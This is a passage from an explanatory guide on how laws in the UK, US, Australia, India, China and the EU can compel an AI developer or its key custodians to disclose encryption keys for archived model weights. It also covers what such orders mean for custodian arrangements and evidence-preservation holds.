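For an archive, the second and third demands are nearly the same, because each model has its own data key. Either way, the developer then depends on the officials to keep what they receive safe. The developer's top priority is to avoid giving up the root key when officials need only one model.

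### Disclosure notices in the United Kingdom

British officials can demand keys under Part III of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*. The police or another public body must have lawfully obtained the encrypted data, or be likely to. They must also believe that the demand is proportionate and that they have no other reasonable way to read the data. The permitted purposes include national security, fighting crime and protecting the country's economic well-being.

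An ordinary notice requires the recipient to supply the data in readable form. The recipient may hand over a key instead, and can choose which one if several would work. A developer that had to open one of its 40 models could therefore give up that model's data key and keep the root key. Officials can insist on a key only in special circumstances, and the police need a chief officer's permission. Officials must also weigh what else the key opens and how the demand would affect the business, so the root key's access to the other 39 models would count against demanding it.

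The definition of a key covers any password, code or other data that helps to make information readable, "with or without other keys". Under that wording, one custodian's share is a key, even though it reveals nothing by itself. Someone who can't decrypt the data without another person's key must still hand over their own. Keys used only for electronic signatures are exempt, so British police couldn't use Part III to obtain the private key of the DNS root. The exemption doesn't cover an archive's decryption keys.

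A person who knowingly fails to comply faces up to two years in prison, or five in cases of national security or child indecency. If prosecutors show that someone once had the key, the court presumes that they still have it. If the accused produces enough evidence to put this in question, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that they still have the key.

The official who receives a key must limit the number of copies, store them securely and destroy them once they are no longer needed. An owner who suffers a loss because officials broke these rules can sue. This describes the Act as it stood in July 2023. A later copy of section 49, *Notices requiring disclosure*, has the same operative wording.

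### Apple and the duty to remain able to decrypt

Part III applies to people who have a key. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 goes further by letting the Home Secretary issue a technical capability notice. The civil liberties group Liberty (2026) describes this as a secret order compelling a company to change its services so that British agencies can use their investigatory powers.

Apple's Advanced Data Protection encrypts users' cloud backups and photos with keys that exist only on the users' devices, so Apple can't decrypt them for anybody. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain in February 2025, after the press reported that the government had sent it a notice. The government reportedly dropped that notice and later issued another. The second notice covers only British users, and Apple has challenged it before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance,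 according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026).

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal's three judges confirmed in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. They rejected the argument that merely confirming this would damage national security. They inferred that the government had authorised the briefings behind earlier press reports, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), and concluded that confirmation would tell adversaries little new. But the judges kept the contents of the notice secret and did not decide whether it is lawful. The parties are aiming for a hearing on its lawfulness in the first half of 2027. Until then, new users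 in Britain can't turn the feature on.

Apple disputes whether the government can use these powers to regulate the security a company offers, and whether the interference with human rights goes further than its purpose requires. A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police. If Apple loses, a company could have to keep a key it would rather not have.

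These notices probably pose little direct risk to a weight archive. They go to communications companies to help agencies with surveillance, and retired weights aren't communications. An AI developer's chat service might fall within the law, but agencies would want its conversation logs rather than its weights. The case matters more for how archives are designed. If a developer gave up every means of decrypting its own archive so that it had nothing to hand over, a government might order it to restore that ability.

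### Lavabit and the US courts

American investigators can seek keys with a subpoena, a search warrant or an order for technical assistance. The best-known test case involved Lavabit, a small email provider owned by Ladar Levison. Judge Agee set out the facts in his opinion for the federal appeals court, *In Re* (Agee, 2014).

On 28 June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to record the addressing details of one customer's emails as they passed through Lavabit, an email service. Its owner, Ladar Levison, at first refused to cooperate. He later let agents install their device, but it couldn't pick out the customer's data because the traffic was encrypted, so the government wanted Lavabit's private keys. Lavabit used only five pairs of keys for all its customers, so exposing one pair could have affected more than 400,000 people.

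Levison offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it at the end of the 60-day order, or earlier if his schedule allowed. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and could not have checked his work. A judge ordered him to hand over the keys by 2 August. He delivered them as 11 pages of largely illegible 4-point type. The judge fined Lavabit and Levison $5,000 a day from 5 August. Two days later, Levison gave up the keys and closed the company.

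The appeals court upheld the penalties in April 2014 because Levison had not raised his main arguments in the lower court. As Stanford Law School's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* also points out, it did not decide whether the law on technical assistance can require a company to disclose keys. It did not rule on the warrant for the keys either. The case shows that a judge was willing to order a company to surrender keys that protected every customer in order to investigate one of them, but it did not settle whether such an order was lawful.

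The judge who issued the warrant called it "very narrow, specific" and thought it reasonable to expect that the government wouldn't collect everyone's data. A developer that surrendered its root key could not rely on similar restraint. But the developer would be in a better position than Levison, because it could quickly produce one data key that opens only the model in question. Investigators could check that key by decrypting the files, so they would have less reason to demand anything else.

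### Why the Fifth Amendment helps custodians little

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people, but not companies, from having to give testimony that could incriminate them. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a person who keeps a company's records can't refuse to produce them, even if doing so would incriminate that person. Prosecutors can't tell the jury that that person handed them over. A smart card or sealed share that a custodian holds for a developer would probably count as a company record.

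A memorised PIN is different because revealing it discloses what is in someone's mind. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that a union official who kept the union's books could refuse to testify about where the missing ones were. State supreme courts disagree about passwords. Pennsylvania's (2019) and Indiana's (2020) refused to make suspects unlock their devices, while New Jersey's (2020) allowed it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear appeals in the Pennsylvania and New Jersey cases.

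Few custodians could benefit from this dispute. The privilege covers only answers that could incriminate the person giving them, and knowing the PIN to an HSM that holds the keys to old models is seldom evidence of a crime. Prosecutors can also obtain an immunity order, which bars them from using the answer against the custodian. A judge can then jail a custodian who still refuses.

### Powers over staff in Australia, India and China

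Some countries have laws that apply directly to the people who run a company's computers. In Australia, section 3LA of the Crimes Act 1914 lets a magistrate order a person to help police read data on a computer covered by a search warrant. The order can go to the owner's employees and contractors, and to the system's current and former administrators. Since 2018, refusal has carried up to five years in prison, or ten if the investigation concerns a serious offence. The Assistance and Access Act 2018 also lets authorities issue notices ordering communications companies to help, including by building new capabilities, but forbids any order that would create a systemic weakness.

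Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act 2000 obliges anyone in charge of a computer resource to help the government decrypt data on it, with a penalty of up to seven years in prison. Under rules made in 2009, a "decryption key holder" may have to disclose the key or help with decryption. China's Counter-Terrorism Law requires telecoms and internet companies to give police and state security agencies technical support, including decryption. A developer choosing where its custodians live should therefore consider their personal legal risk as well as the company's.

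### The European Union's power to evaluate models

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can evaluate a model when the information it has collected is insufficient, or when the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. It can request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code, according to its *Article 92* page. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

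The draft detailed rules also listed model weights and access to the infrastructure hosting the model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that the Commission would be able to inspect the weights. The first recital of the final regulation, published on EUR-Lex, keeps Article 92's wording about technical means and source code.

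Article 92 does not mention encryption keys, and its purpose is to let experts examine a model. A developer could probably comply by decrypting an archived model and letting the experts test it on the developer's machines. If the Commission asked for the weights, the developer could supply a decrypted copy and keep its root key. Both options require the developer to still have the key.

It is less clear how far the power covers retired models. The Act as adopted gives providers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, and many archived models predate August 2025. The Commission might still want to examine one, for example if a model in use was derived from it.

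### What an order means for the seven custodians

Most orders go to the company, whose lawyers then ask the custodians to act. British law makes this the normal route. If both a company and an employee have a key, officials must give the notice to a senior officer, such as a director, unless none is available or doing so would defeat its purpose.

A company also counts as having any key that is held by someone under its control, or that it has an immediate right to obtain. A key share held by an employee therefore counts as the company's. A share held by an outside custodian who is free to refuse the company's requests may not, so officials could serve the notice on that person directly. Outside custodians are a useful check on the company because they are independent of it, but this also means they may have to deal with the police without its lawyers.

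A British notice can require its recipient, and everyone else who learns of it, to keep it secret, and disclosing it carries up to five years in prison. If officials serve it on an employee because they suspect the directors, the employee can't warn the employer but can consult a lawyer. The 2000 Act provides a defence if the disclosure came from software that automatically signals when a key is no longer secure, and the person could not reasonably have stopped it. A developer could set up such an alert from the beginning, so that every use of an HSM notifies all seven custodians. In the United States, a witness who receives a grand jury subpoena is normally free to talk about it, though judges can order communications companies to stay silent.

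Secret orders to individual custodians would be hard to carry out against the example archive because officials would need five cards, the PINs and an HSM locked in a safe that other staff control. The backup is a more likely target because officials could recover the root key from four shares and one encrypted copy. They could copy the shares one by one and then seize the encrypted copy. The annual check of the sealed bags might reveal this, unless officials had let each custodian reseal the share with a witness who was also bound to silence.

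A former custodian who kept a key share must surrender it under a British notice, even years after leaving. Someone who no longer has the share must still disclose any information that would help officials find the key, such as the successor's name. Because the court presumes that a former holder still has the key, a signed record of the handover protects both the person who left and the developer. American appeals courts disagree on whether former employees who still have company records can claim the Fifth Amendment privilege. The Eleventh Circuit refused it in 1992, and the Second Circuit allowed it in 1999.

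Custodians should know in advance what to do if an officer arrives with an order for their keys. The developer can give each of them the number of an outside lawyer whom it pays but who represents only the custodian. It can also ask them to notify the developer immediately, unless the order forbids this, and to hand over only what the order covers.

### Does a quorum in several countries prevent compulsion?

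Some designers of key systems spread custodians over several countries so that no single government can force a quorum to act. For example, a developer might have three custodians in the United States, two in Britain and two in Switzerland, and require four of the seven shares to open the backup. No country could then open it alone or stop the others from opening it by keeping its own custodians away.

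The arrangement protects the key from a government that acts alone and directly against the custodians. Any two of the three governments could cooperate to obtain the four shares needed, because even the two smaller groups of custodians hold four between them. Britain and the United States routinely assist each other in criminal cases. With one custodian in each of seven countries, four governments would have to cooperate, but the developer would find it much harder to bring the custodians together for its own sessions.

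A government can also avoid this problem by ordering the company to assemble the quorum. American courts generally require a party to produce whatever is in its "possession, custody, or control", anywhere in the world. In 1984 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $25,000 a day, about $1.8 million in total, against the Bank of Nova Scotia. The bank had been slow to produce records from its Caribbean branches because local secrecy laws protected them. A developer that regularly calls its seven custodians together to restore models would struggle to convince a judge that it can't do so under a court order.

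The developer could write an agreement that lets custodians refuse its requests whenever they believe it is acting under compulsion. Owners of offshore trusts have tried something similar. In *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999), a couple had put money in a Cook Islands trust whose terms removed them as trustees if a court ordered them to bring it back. They told an American judge that they could not comply, and the judge jailed them for contempt. The appeals court upheld the decision because it did not believe they had lost control of the money. A judge might treat a developer the same way if its custodians refused only when the request came from a court.

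A developer's claim that it cannot hand over the keys is more convincing when the custodians are independent, with their own employers and a right to refuse any request. But then they can also refuse the developer, and a dispute that has nothing to do with a government may make the archive unreadable. A government can also block access. If the United States forbade its three resident custodians to take part, for example through sanctions, the other four could open the backup but would be one card short of unlocking an HSM.

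Spreading custodians across countries slows a government that demands the keys. Foreign custodians can challenge the demand in their own courts, and the delay gives the developer's lawyers time to persuade a judge to limit the order to one model. But delay protects an archive less than it protects an email service. Levison delayed the FBI for 40 days, and investigators permanently lost the data that passed through Lavabit, his email service, in that time. The weights of a retired model don't change, so a government that waits a year gets the same files.

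### Orders to keep the key

A court can also order a developer to preserve evidence, though the duty often begins earlier, once the developer can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the evidence is an encrypted model, a judge is likely to treat destroying the last copy of its key as destroying the evidence, even if the encrypted files survive.

In American federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic information and nobody can restore or replace it. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against that party. If the party was only careless, the judge can order milder measures to make up for the harm. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

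A court order to preserve data can conflict with a developer's other promises. In *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep records of ChatGPT's output that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its commitments to users. The duty to keep new records ended that September. The order covered conversation logs, not weights or keys, but the newspaper had also asked the court in its original complaint to order the destruction of models trained on its articles. A developer facing such a request may have to keep a model's weights and key as evidence for years, then destroy every copy of the key if it loses.

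A legal hold has to reach the people who manage keys, not just the storage team. It should cover the model's wrapped data key, the root key that unwraps it, the HSMs, and enough cards and shares for a quorum. Staff should cancel any key deletion scheduled in a cloud key service at once, before the waiting period ends.

The hold also affects work that seems unrelated to the case. If the developer wants to erase a different model by changing the root key, staff must first show that the model under the hold can be decrypted with the new key. If the dispute is about the archive itself, such as whether somebody copied a model, the old HSM and its logs may be evidence, and the developer should not wipe them. Before any ceremony that destroys a key, a lawyer should check the register for holds and sign the script.
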